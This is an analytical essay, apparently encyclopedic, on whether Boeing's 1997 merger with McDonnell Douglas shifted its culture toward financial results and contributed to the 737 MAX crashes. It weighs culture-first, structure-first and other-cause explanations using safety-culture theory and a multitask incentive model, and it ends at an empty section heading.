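# Boeing's engineering culture after the McDonnell Douglas merger

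## Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the claim about the 737 MAX

Boeing is an American manufacturer of airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft, founded by William Boeing in 1916. On 1 August 1997 it merged with McDonnell Douglas, a smaller American rival that did mainly defence work. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Many journalists, academics, congressional staff and former employees have since linked the crashes to the merger. They say that McDonnell Douglas's managers brought with them a habit of putting financial results first, which displaced the priorities of Boeing's engineers and led to the crashes.

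Twenty-one years is a long time for a merger to keep affecting a company, though. In that time, Boeing had four chief executives, Airbus became a much stronger competitor, and the regulator reorganized the way it approved aircraft. Linking the merger to the 737 MAX therefore requires several intermediate steps, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

### The two companies and the merger

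In 1996, Boeing earned about 75% of its revenue from commercial aircraft and 25% from defence and space, according to the *Proxy Statement* (1997) in which Boeing and McDonnell Douglas explained their merger to shareholders. McDonnell Douglas was close to the reverse, with 73% from military aircraft, missiles, space and electronics, and 24% from airliners.

McDonnell Douglas's airliners were losing their market. Regulators measure an aircraft maker's position by its backlog, the value of aircraft that customers have ordered but not yet received. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997), McDonnell Douglas's share of the world backlog fell from around 19% in 1988 to around 6% in 1996, while Boeing's stood at 64%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition authority, interviewed more than forty airlines and concluded that the vast majority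 would no longer consider buying a Douglas aircraft. It attributed the decline to several decades of investing far less than competitors in new products, factories and research. Critics of the merger can fairly cite that record when they describe the management habits Boeing took on. However, the FTC was judging competition, so it did not need to establish whether McDonnell Douglas invested little because its managers preferred to or because the airliner business could not pay for more.

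Executives of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas met to discuss a full merger in December 1994 and gave up a year later over price. McDonnell Douglas wanted a premium of about 30% over the market value of its shares, and Boeing would pay no more than 10%. Boeing then bought Rockwell's aerospace and defence business for about $3.1 billion. On the day that purchase closed, 6 December 1996, Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, telephoned his counterpart at McDonnell Douglas, Harry Stonecipher. Boeing's managers wanted to move quickly because they expected McDonnell Douglas to bid within a week for the defence business of Hughes Electronics, which Boeing did not want to acquire along with McDonnell Douglas. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 14 December. They told shareholders that defence and airliner orders tend to rise and fall at different times, so a company with plenty of both would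 be steadier. Boeing's directors had heard about the difficulty of combining two corporate cultures as one item in a briefing on 9 December.

Each McDonnell Douglas share became 1.3 Boeing shares. Boeing issued 277.3 million new shares, according to its annual filing for 1998, or roughly 28% of the enlarged company. Just before completion, Boeing (1997) valued the deal at $16.3 billion (lower figures of $13 or $14 billion use earlier share prices). Former McDonnell Douglas directors received a third of the seats on Boeing's board, somewhat more than their shareholders' stake. One McDonnell Douglas director, James S. McDonnell III, voted against the merger, partly because Boeing would not add his family's name to its own and he feared that employees would see it as a takeover of McDonnell Douglas. People today complain instead that McDonnell Douglas in effect took over Boeing.

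### Who has run Boeing since 1996

Condit stayed on as chairman and chief executive after the merger, and Stonecipher became president and chief operating officer. Stonecipher retired in 2002 and returned as chief executive in December 2003, when Condit left. The difference between his two jobs matters because for the first six years after the merger, every decision he made was subject to Condit's. The jobs are easy to confuse. Even the congressional investigators who quoted a 2004 interview with Stonecipher gave his earlier title, although he was chief executive by then.

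| Chief executive | In office | Training | Earlier employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Condit | 1996–2003 | Engineering | Boeing, from 1965 |
| Harry Stonecipher | 2003–2005 | Physics | General Electric, Sundstrand, McDonnell Douglas |
| Jim McNerney | 2005–2015 | Business | Procter & Gamble, McKinsey, General Electric, 3M |
| Dennis Muilenburg | 2015–2019 | Aerospace engineering | Boeing for his whole career |
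| David Calhoun | 2020–2024 | Accounting | General Electric, Nielsen, Blackstone |
| Kelly Ortberg | 2024– | Mechanical engineering | Texas Instruments, Rockwell Collins |

Boeing's chief financial officer at the time served as interim chief executive in 2005 and again at the turn of 2020. Calhoun left the same year a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Ortberg was still chief executive in July 2026, when Compton (2026) reported in *New Boeing aircraft development hampered by backlog of existing orders, says CEO* that Boeing had begun early work on a possible new jet.

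The table does not show engineers giving way to accountants. Condit, an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing, agreed to the merger and then moved the headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. Muilenburg, another career Boeing engineer, was in charge when the 737 MAX entered service and when both aircraft crashed. Of the six, only Stonecipher came from McDonnell Douglas, and three had worked at General Electric. If Boeing imported its culture, it therefore had at least two possible sources. However, a degree is weak evidence of what a manager will reward, since an engineer can also run a company for its share price.

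### The 737 MAX and the two crashes

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a single-aisle jet that regulators first approved in 1967. Boeing had not planned to build it. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its own single-aisle jet with new engines that Airbus said would cut fuel use by up to 15%. The following month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737 and that an all-new small aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned McNerney that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had committed to the re-engined 737. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. The larger engines had to sit further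 forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later with 189 people aboard. A diver died during the recovery. The day before the flight, mechanics had fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS responded to the false reading by forcing the nose down more than twenty times, according to *Boeing 737 MAX*, a case study of the company's failures by Larcker and Tayan of Stanford's business school.

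Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The pilots switched the system off, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but according to Larcker and Tayan they could not level the aircraft by hand against the force of the air on its tail. Regulators around the world grounded the roughly 400 aircraft in service, and the US regulator did not let the type fly again until November 2020.

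### How the 737 MAX won approval

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must issue a *type certificate*, its finding that the design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that changes a certified design can apply for an *amended type certificate*, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes and whatever they affect. The rules in force on the date of the application still apply in principle, but the manufacturer may ask for exceptions if an area is unaffected or if compliance would be impractical or would not add materially to safety.

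The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 1967 aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes one exception to current rules in detail. The 737 lacked the central system that other modern airliners use to display faults and help pilots decide which to deal with first. In June 2012 a Boeing employee gave a presentation acknowledging that the plane's alerts would fail the current rule. The plan was to argue that compliance was impractical, with help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument.

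Experts disagree about how much the choice of certificate mattered. A committee that the US Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes asked a wide range of people whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer 737 MAX, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate. An international panel of regulators took a middle position. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but that the process dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes, and Boeing had listed 201 significant ones. The engineer has the stronger argument on at least one point, because a wholly new design would have had no old cockpit to preserve, and Boeing would have had a much weaker case for leaving out the alerting system.

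For more than fifty years, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checking, as regulators elsewhere do, because those employees know the product and the FAA's own staff is limited. In November 2005 it combined several older schemes into *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA). Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to do certification work on its behalf, and the company sets up a unit of its own employees to do it. Boeing pays the members of its unit, known as authorized representatives in the years of the 737 MAX, while they act for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. The committee examined no other manufacturer's unit, so its finding does not show whether Boeing was unusual or ODA generally works this way.

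### Culture, structure and incentives

The word "culture" is more useful in a narrower sense than the one common in discussions of Boeing, where it often covers everything that went wrong. The test of whether a problem is cultural is what would have to change for people to behave differently.

*Culture* is the shared habits, values and assumptions that guide what people do when no rule applies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which authorized representatives knew of a safety concern about the 737 MAX and raised it inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA. Because no rule required them to tell the FAA, their choice is evidence about Boeing's culture.

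*Structure* is who reports to whom, who can stop a decision, and which units and committees exist. In the organization Boeing (1997) announced on 4 August, the head of the airliner division joined an Executive Council that reported to an "Office of the Chairman", made up of Condit and Stonecipher. This put Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas, above the people who designed Boeing's airliners, regardless of what any of them believed about engineering.

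*Incentives* are what an organization measures, pays, promotes and punishes. Stonecipher's incentives at Boeing included the stock options he brought from McDonnell Douglas, which covered 900,000 shares and were worth $46.3 million at the share price on 10 June 1997. The merger converted them into options on 1.17 million Boeing shares, so each $1 rise in Boeing's share price was worth up to $1.17 million to him.

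The three can be defined separately but are hard to tell apart in practice. An authorized representative who keeps quiet may share his colleagues' assumptions, have no assigned contact at the FAA, or be thinking about his next promotion. Condit combined two of the three in 1997, when he predicted that the shared office at the top would "help create the new culture necessary for future success".

### The claim in four links

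Spelled out, the common account is a chain:

1. The merger changed who led Boeing.
2. The new leaders changed the company's priorities, from engineering towards financial results.
3. The new priorities changed engineering decisions.
4. Those decisions caused the crashes.

Larcker and Tayan come close to making the whole claim. They describe McDonnell Douglas as a company that emphasized financial performance and Boeing as one that put engineering quality first, and they say Boeing's focus shifted once Stonecipher held a senior post and a former McDonnell Douglas executive became chief financial officer. These events were more spread out than that suggests. Boeing's own people still ran the airliner division and the finance department in August 1997, and the McDonnell Douglas executive, Mike Sears, did not take over finance until 2000.

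The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure is more careful about the claim than many who cite it. Its staff give the merger about two pages of background and attribute the claim throughout to press reports, "many observers" and current and former employees, several of whom remembered the old Boeing as an engineer's paradise. They also cite the economist William Lazonick, who argues that dividends and share buybacks took money away from safety. The staff themselves attribute the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. These explanations are compatible with the chain, but mostly concern its last two links.

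People who accept the whole chain can still disagree about what drove it. On the *culture-first reading*, McDonnell Douglas's managers brought values and beliefs that spread through Boeing, and its pay schemes and reporting lines then changed to match. On the *structure-first reading*, Boeing changed what it paid for and who could overrule whom, people adjusted their behaviour, and their values changed later. The order of events should help decide between them. If engineers' attitudes had shifted before pay and authority did, the structure-first reading would be hard to defend. The disagreement also matters in practice because a board that accepts the culture-first reading will replace leaders and preach safety, while one that accepts the structure-first reading will rewrite bonuses and give somebody the power to stop a programme.

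The *other-causes reading* explains the 737 MAX crashes without most of the causal chain from the merger. Airbus launched the A320neo, American Airlines threatened to leave, the FAA handed more work to manufacturers, engineers misjudged how pilots would react, and one airline flew with a bad sensor. Boeing might have faced all of these without the merger. Anyone who holds this reading has to show that Boeing would then also have built MCAS to act on a single sensor.

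## Theory: how culture, structure and incentives can each change the others

The structure-first reading of Boeing owes most to Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters who advised US investigators on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Hopkins (2025), in *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, traces the crashes to a late twentieth-century shift towards shareholder returns, and gives a chapter to changing incentives. Much of the book's theory comes from earlier work by two psychologists, Geert Hofstede and Edgar Schein, though Schein also gave some of the best reasons for doubting it.

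### How structure could create culture

Hopkins (2019), in *Organising for Safety*, argued that culture comes from the way a company is organized. If business units largely run themselves, for instance, profit and production can take precedence over safety. Companies that want a different culture usually try to teach it with workshops and lists of values, which Hopkins argued seldom works. He wrote on the book's first page, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019), that structure determines culture "to a large extent", which leaves room for other causes.

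Hopkins's clearest example is punctuality on the railways. *The use and abuse of culture* (Hopkins, 2018) describes rail companies whose trains have to arrive within three minutes of the timetable. Staff compile the figures twice a day for top management. A late driver has to explain himself to a supervisor and, if the reason is poor, to someone more senior, who in extreme cases can fine him or suspend him for the day. After a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales, investigators listed the devotion to punctuality among the causes, because the driver had been speeding to make up time. Hopkins argues that measurement and punishment had produced that devotion without anyone needing to preach it.

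So far this explains only why people obey. To explain how their values change, Hopkins relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. Many drivers once thought seat belts were unnecessary. When the law required them, people buckled up to avoid a fine, the habit stuck, and eventually they felt unsafe without a belt. The example is plausible but doesn't isolate dissonance as the cause, since people may also have changed their minds because they learned that seat belts save lives.

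The claim in the railway example that checking up on late drivers creates a culture of punctuality is partly circular. Hopkins defines culture as "the way we do things around here" and insists that practices are the culture rather than a cause of it, but checking up on drivers is itself a practice. The narrower sense of culture, as what guides people when no rule applies, avoids this circularity and requires better evidence, such as whether drivers still sped when nobody was checking if they were late.

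Hopkins gets much of his confidence in structure from Hofstede. *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (Hopkins, 2025), which criticizes Boeing's 2025 values campaign, quotes Hofstede's view that nobody can reliably change adults' shared values according to a plan, whereas changes in structures and systems affect shared practices fairly predictably. Hofstede based this view on a study of 20 units from ten Danish and Dutch organizations, including a toy manufacturer and two police forces. He describes the method in *The concept of culture* (BBVA OpenMind). Researchers interviewed nine people in each unit, then surveyed random samples of managers, professionals and other staff. In *The Business of International Business is Culture*, Hofstede (1994) reported that practices differed greatly between units, but values differed only modestly after accounting for factors such as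 nationality, education and age. He concluded that employees acquire their values as children and that an employer cannot change them. He advised managers who want a different culture to change the structure and then the controls, along with policies on recruitment, training and promotion.

Hofstede's study does not fully support Hopkins's argument. Hofstede compared different units at about the same time and did not follow any of them through a reorganization, so his advice on what to change is an inference. *The organizational culture project*, a page on Hofstede's website, also warns that the sample was not representative. The biggest gap is that by "values" Hofstede means broad feelings about good and evil or safe and dangerous, which he says people learn before the age of ten. An engineer's conviction that the schedule should wait for one more test is much more specific and probably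 comes from training and work, so an employer might well be able to change it.

Hopkins also builds on Schein's remark that leaders create cultures by what they systematically pay attention to, including what they "measure, control, reward". Hopkins adds that a chief executive cannot do this in person and has to build it into the organization. A company that wants quality needs enough inspectors, rewards for good work, and a reporting line from the inspectors to an executive in charge of quality that bypasses the local business manager.

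BP tried the opposite at Texas City. A few months before the explosion, it ran workshops that taught staff to notice early signs of danger. They became fairly good at this and began filing reports, but BP had assigned no extra resources to deal with them, so no action followed and the staff lost heart. Hopkins rightly treats this as a failure of teaching without structure. Yet the workshops did change what people noticed and reported, at least for a while, which is more than a strict structure-first theory would predict.

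### The case for starting with culture

Schein treated beliefs as a more fundamental cause than Hopkins's quotation suggests. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) divides culture into three levels. *Artifacts* are what a visitor can observe, such as the offices, the dress code and company records. *Values* are what people say they care about. *Basic assumptions*, the deepest level, are what members take for granted and usually could not state. A group acquires these assumptions by solving problems. People come to value a solution that works, and after enough successes they stop questioning it. For Schein, a group's shared perceptions and ways of thinking are the "ultimate causal determinant" of its attitudes and behaviour. If Schein is right, a company could change its formal structure quickly without changing how its people make judgements.

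Schein applied this to mergers. Two companies may cooperate well at first and then drift into conflict, sometimes ending in a sale, because they never agreed on basic assumptions. This only partly fits the culture-first reading of Boeing. Schein's account predicts a clash but not which side will win, and the popular account depends on one side winning. The winner would most obviously be the side that holds the senior posts, and who holds them is a matter of structure.

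Hudson argued in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that even a thorough management system cannot guarantee safety unless the organization's culture supports it. The collapse of Barings, a British bank, illustrates this. Its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings, and they presumably had the authority to act. The group treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for not balancing the books first, but "there was always something else more pressing".

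People who favour structural explanations interpret this kind of inaction differently. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure*, an article from England's health-service safety investigators, treats the silence of hospital staff as evidence about "the system they are working in" and not about their character. The same dispute arises over the Boeing employees who raised concerns about the 737 MAX inside the company but did not take them to the FAA. Silence alone cannot settle it, but it would help to know whether others in the same position, with the same bosses and pay, spoke up.

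The culture-first argument is hardest to answer when it turns to the executives, because somebody has to choose the incentives. Schein and Schein (2016), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, describe founders who first impose their own beliefs and then embed them in the organization, so that a leader who believes in teamwork might introduce team rewards. Hofstede likewise thought that the values of founders and leaders become the daily practices of everybody else. (He also wrote that "structure should follow culture", but he was discussing how multinationals should coordinate their business units, so the phrase has little bearing on Boeing.)

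Hopkins does not really deny any of this. In his 2018 talk, he said that outside pressures shape leaders' priorities, priorities shape structure, and structure shapes culture. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Boeing's failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values*, his Boeing book also attacks hazardous managerial ideologies. An ideology is a set of beliefs, so the two readings nearly agree about the company's leaders. They still differ on where Boeing's executives got their priorities and whether engineers had to share those priorities before the engineering suffered.

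Research on the first of these questions is thin. *Culture Creation and Change* (Kim, Toh and Baik, 2022) reviewed 74 studies of where cultures come from and found three kinds of explanation: cultures may adapt to the demands of the environment, they may reflect a leader's personal traits, or leaders may recreate cultures they knew earlier in their careers, which is called *cultural transfer*. Cultural transfer is close to what people allege about Stonecipher, though he could have brought his habits from General Electric as easily as from McDonnell Douglas. Adaptation fits the other-causes reading, with competition from Airbus as the environmental demand. The review found the evidence incomplete, and only 15 of the 74 studies used a full set of measures of organizational culture. Cultural transfer is a reasonable hypothesis about Boeing, but the literature gives little idea of how often it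 happens.

### Reason's middle position

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought both sides were partly right. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he distinguished what an organization *is*, meaning its members' beliefs and attitudes, from what it *has*, meaning its structures, controls and policies. He argued that safety needs both, but that managers can change structures, controls and policies more easily. Direct persuasion rarely changes adults' beliefs, but acting in a new way can change how people think.

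In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, a complex system has many layers of defence, such as warning systems, procedures and trained operators. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Controls in one layer don't close the holes in another. Reason believed that only culture was widespread enough to open holes in every layer and leave them unrepaired.

Reason's example from the Royal Navy shows how hard it is to say whether culture or incentives came first. Between the 1860s and the 1880s Britain fought no major power, and steam was replacing sail, so crews had too little to do and officers set them to polishing. Crews competed to have the shiniest ship, and sailors took armoured watertight doors off their hinges and rubbed them until they gleamed and no longer kept out water. Reason calls this a display culture. He also says that a sparkling ship was the main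 way to get promoted, which is an incentive, and that the polishing began because of peace and a new technology, which are neither culture nor incentives.

Hopkins would mostly agree with Reason's practical advice. Reason wrote that a safe culture comes from "practical down-to-earth measures". To get people to report their own mistakes, he advised companies to protect their names, keep the department that analyses reports separate from the managers who punish, make reporting easy and respond quickly with useful feedback. He thought trust mattered more than any of these, so he rejected a general amnesty, believing that staff who see reckless colleagues go unpunished lose respect for the system. Hopkins disagrees about amnesty and would guarantee that neither the person who reports nor anyone named in the report suffers for it. Both want rules that people will believe in, so neither relies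 on structure alone.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how an incentive could damage work that nobody meant to discourage, which none of these writers explains exactly. In the model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, so pay affects which tasks get the worker's attention as well as rewarding effort. The paper's running example is teaching. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may work harder, but they will also move effort away from things the test misses, such as curiosity and clear writing.

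The worker in the model chooses how much effort to give each task and bears a personal cost that depends on all of them together. She increases her effort on a task until one more unit costs her as much as it brings in. Two tasks compete if more effort on one makes each further unit of effort on the other more costly to her, as it will if both draw on the same working day. A larger bonus for the measured task then pulls effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some unmeasured work without extra pay because they care about it or enjoy it; otherwise, there would be no unmeasured effort for the bonus to reduce.

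The following illustration applies the model to an aircraft engineer, with invented numbers. She puts effort *s* into meeting the schedule, which her employer measures, and effort *q* into looking for hidden risks, which it cannot. Each unit of *s* earns her a reward *b*. Each unit of *q* earns nothing, but she values it at *v* because she thinks it matters. Her cost is (*s*² + *q*²)/2 + 0.5*sq*, and the last term makes the two tasks compete. She does best when

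*s* + 0.5*q* = *b* and *q* + 0.5*s* = *v*,

which gives

*s* = (*b* − 0.5*v*)/0.75 and *q* = (*v* − 0.5*b*)/0.75.

| Case | Reward *b* | Her own valuation *v* | Schedule effort *s* | Hidden-risk effort *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Larger schedule reward | 1.6 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| Weaker concern for hidden risks | 1 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the engineer cares about hidden risks as much as before but spends 60% less effort on them. In the third row, her pay has not changed. An accident investigator who found only that engineers had neglected a hidden risk could not tell the two cases apart. Evidence of more work on the schedule would not be enough either, since *s* rises in both cases, though by much more when the reward is the cause. Pay records would help because they show *b* directly, and so would candid testimony about what engineers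 thought important, which bears on *v*.

If managers begin to punish engineers who raise problems, those engineers have less reason to look for hidden risks, even though their beliefs have not changed. In the model, this change in incentives looks the same as a fall in *v*. Neither pay records nor a survey that asked engineers only about their values would show this change.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are mostly structural. An employer can weaken the bonus, and in some cases it is best to pay none, even when the paid task can be measured perfectly. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. At an aircraft maker, the engineers who look for hidden risks would then get no bonus for meeting the schedule.

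### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Order of events | Units with different incentives | Reform of one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-first | New beliefs come before new pay and authority | Attitudes follow contact with McDonnell Douglas managers, whatever the local incentives | New leaders and values improve conduct under the old pay scheme |
| Structure-first | Pay and authority change, then conduct, then beliefs | Attitudes follow local pay and authority, even under the same top executives | New pay and authority improve conduct; a values campaign alone fades |
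| Other-causes | Changes follow outside events, such as the A320neo launch in 2010 | Neglect is worst on programmes with a strong rival | Neither reform does much while competition and regulation stay the same |

The first column is harder to test than it looks, because a careful version of the culture-first reading requires only that the executives' beliefs came first. On that version, the executives then changed the incentives and the engineers followed, which is the order the structure-first reading also predicts. Evidence about engineers therefore cannot separate the two readings, but evidence about what the executives believed before they changed anything might, particularly if executives with no McDonnell Douglas background made the same choices.

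The time between the merger and the 737 MAX is hard to explain with either Hopkins's or Schein's theory. Hopkins rejects the idea that a large company needs five to seven years to change its culture, and says the change begins as soon as top managers behave differently and there are consequences. If so, a later chief executive could have reversed whatever culture arrived in 1997 just as quickly, and it would have lasted until 2011 only if somebody kept the incentives for it in place. Schein's theory has the opposite problem, because the deeper a culture lies, the longer Boeing's own engineers should have kept their old assumptions under any management. The culture should then have changed largely through retirement and hiring.

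Comparing Boeing's divisions is a better test, because they shared the same top executives, but it has two problems. Schein expected units with different histories to have different cultures, so a difference between two divisions may predate their pay schemes. Engineers who dislike a unit's priorities may also leave it, so a difference may partly reflect who stayed. The best evidence would come from engineers who moved between units. Hopkins thinks culture belongs to the group and that people can change their attitudes at the factory gate, so these engineers should soon behave like their new colleagues. If they kept their old habits for years, that would support Schein's view.

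A successful reform does not prove what caused the problem, even though reforms seem to be the nearest thing to an experiment. In the third row of the illustration, the engineer's concern for hidden risks has weakened. Her employer could bring *q* back to 0.67 by cutting the schedule reward from 1 to 0.4, even though pay did not cause the problem. But *s* would then drop to 0.07, and very little would get done on time.

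A reform can also fail to undo a problem that pay did cause. Suppose a reward of 1.6 stays in place for years and the engineer's beliefs adjust to her behaviour, as Hopkins thinks beliefs do, so that her own valuation slips from 1 to 0.8. Her effort on hidden risks falls to zero. If the company then returns the reward to 1, that effort recovers only to 0.4, compared with 0.67 originally. Someone who looked only at the years after the reform would conclude that values, rather than pay, had caused the problem from the start.

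## Testimony and press reports from the merger years

Accounts of Boeing from before October 2018 are free of hindsight about the crashes of two of its aircraft. The fullest is *Boeing VS. Boeing* by Jerry Useem (2000), then a writer at the business magazine *Fortune*. He described a company "at war with itself". Engineers were sending Condit angry e-mails because, for the first time since it launched the jet age, Boeing had no plans for an all-new airliner. Many blamed the merger. A joke in Seattle at the time was that "McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money", and more than one analyst spoke of a "reverse takeover".

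### Who got the top jobs

Boeing's side held most of the board seats after the merger, which doesn't fit the joke that McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money. When the merger closed, Boeing named twelve directors, eight from its own side and four who had been directors of McDonnell Douglas: Stonecipher, John McDonnell, John Biggs and Kenneth Duberstein (Boeing, 1997). Under the terms the two companies sent to shareholders, McDonnell Douglas could pick only people Boeing found acceptable. Condit also said he had the board's approval before he met Stonecipher about the deal, in remarks that The Spokesman-Review reported in December 1996.

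The executives are harder to count, partly because the answer changed over time.

| Group | Date | Members | From McDonnell Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | August 1997 | 12 | 4 |
| Office of the Chairman | August 1997 | 2 | 1 (Stonecipher) |
| Executive Council | August 1997 | 8 | At least 1 (Jim Palmer) |
| Unit heads in the defence and space group | August 1997 | 4 | 2 (Mike Sears, David Swain) |
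| Executives named to a new Office of the Chairman | March 2002 | 3 | At least 2 (Sears, Swain) |

Boeing left out the earlier employers of several council members when it announced their jobs, so any count of members by former company is a minimum. In 1997, Boeing's people held the three biggest jobs below the top. Ron Woodard ran airliners, Boyd Givan ran finance and Alan Mulally ran defence and space, which put McDonnell Douglas's fighter business under a Boeing manager. Of the other two unit heads under Mulally, one came from Boeing and the other came from Rockwell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Shuffles Execs, Operations*.

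By 2002 the balance had shifted toward executives from McDonnell Douglas. The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002) reports that Condit, preparing for Stonecipher's retirement, named three executives to a new Office of the Chairman. At least two of them had come from McDonnell Douglas. If there was a takeover, it happened through promotions over five years, throughout which Condit was chief executive.

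In an interview that a user reposted on PPRuNe, a forum for pilots, the sociologist Leon Grunberg said that John McDonnell and Stonecipher became Boeing's largest shareholders. This can't be true of Stonecipher. The shares, options and stock units in his 1994 contract would together have converted into just under 2 million Boeing shares, or about 0.2% of the merged company. McDonnell Douglas's directors and executive officers as a group held 26.6 million of its shares in June 1997, which would have become about 34.6 million Boeing shares, or 3.6%. This was far from a controlling stake, but it was nearly four times what Boeing's own directors and officers held, so the McDonnell Douglas group had much more personal wealth tied to the share price.

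### The production shutdown of 1997

In October 1997, two months after the merger closed, Boeing stopped building 737s and 747s for 25 days. Almost all the causes of the shutdown predated Stonecipher's arrival, so it is the best evidence for the view that the old Boeing needed financial discipline.

Useem compared Boeing's airliners to customized houses. An airline could choose from 109 shades of white paint and 20,000 arrangements of galleys and lavatories. To keep track of an aircraft's four million parts, Boeing used a manual numbering system called effectivity, which dated from its Second World War bombers. Changing one part of a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings. About 30% of drawings had a part with the wrong number, and a worker called an expediter then fetched a spare from elsewhere in the plant, sometimes by bicycle. The factories therefore kept tubs of spare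 parts worth millions of dollars. Earlier attempts at automation had left Boeing with 450 computer systems, few of which could exchange data.

In 1994 Woodard began replacing all this with a standard set of options and four off-the-shelf software packages. The project soon fell behind, partly because workers thought it threatened their jobs. Woodard also cut prices deeply to win 67% of the airliner market. He apparently believed forecasts that the new system would lower costs by 25% before Boeing had to deliver the aircraft, so his prices made sense only if the project finished on time. Orders rose sharply, and production stalled when Boeing tried to double its output halfway through the changeover.

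Boeing's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (1999) says the halt lasted about a month and attributes it to shortages of materials and parts, thousands of new employees, and a great deal of work done out of sequence, without mentioning the discounts or the numbering system. When McDonnell Douglas's directors approved the merger in December 1996, they had already counted Boeing's steep rise in production among the things that would make the two companies hard to combine.

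The shutdown is better evidence against the old Boeing than the company's $178 million loss for 1997, its first in half a century. Useem linked the loss to the shutdown, but in January 1998 Condit announced a $1.4 billion pre-tax charge on the old Douglas airliners, mostly to write down inventory, and said it would put the whole year into loss (Boeing 1998). Those airliners made up only 54 of the 375 jets Boeing delivered in 1997 (Boeing 1998). The loss therefore owed a good deal to McDonnell Douglas's failures too.

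A competent finance department might have stopped Woodard from selling aircraft based on savings that did not exist yet. But he was a salesman chasing market share, so his mistake doesn't show that engineers had too much power at Boeing. A company that doesn't know what an aircraft costs can find out without ranking profit margins above engineering.

### Why Condit wanted Stonecipher

On 5 August 1998, after stock analysts had harshly criticized Boeing's results, Condit called his senior airliner managers together. With tears in his eyes, he told them that he would never suffer such humiliation again, then left the room. Stonecipher stayed and warned the managers that somebody else would be running the place if they did not improve. He watched two more weekly meetings and decided that nothing had changed. "So I said, 'Phil, it's time,'" he told Useem. Condit dismissed Woodard, and several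 other long-serving managers also left.

Condit publicly took responsibility for the decision and gave a financial reason for it. He expected the airliner business to produce "significant, double-digit operating margins", according to Boeing (1998), and he chose Mulally to achieve them. This was one of the plainest financial demands of the period, and it came from a career Boeing engineer who gave the job to another Boeing veteran.

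Stonecipher was blunter, telling Seattle's Rotary Club in 1998 that Boeing was "arrogant", that its past financial performance was "absolutely dismal" and that he was embarrassed to see it worth only a quarter as much as Microsoft. At McDonnell Douglas, he had said that he would rather sell ten aircraft and make a million dollars than sell a hundred and make a thousand. The company's share price quadrupled while he was there. Useem also reports that many years earlier, when Stonecipher worked at General Electric, he called Boeing arrogant over dinner with its then chairman. His beliefs therefore came before the changes in pay and authority, as the culture-first reading requires, but they may date from his 26 years at General Electric rather than his three or so at McDonnell Douglas.

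Condit's beliefs are harder to determine. He liked consensus, and in the mid-1990s he had sent several hundred managers on a programme in which a poet read them *Beowulf*. By 2000, he said, people assumed somebody was holding him hostage in his office. He told Useem that he had wanted someone to balance his own style, which some colleagues considered too abstract and averse to conflict. "I don't believe I could have done it without someone like Harry," he said.

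Condit's explanation may be true, but he gave it three years after the merger, when the alternative was to admit that his deputy had outmanoeuvred him. Stonecipher's post was also part of the merger agreement, and McDonnell Douglas's directors counted it among the attractions of the deal. Condit may have found Stonecipher useful only after having to work with him. Condit's actions are better evidence than his explanation. He sacked Woodard, demanded the margins and kept Stonecipher on, and Boeing's board extended Stonecipher's tenure beyond the usual retirement age.

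### Lessons in valuation

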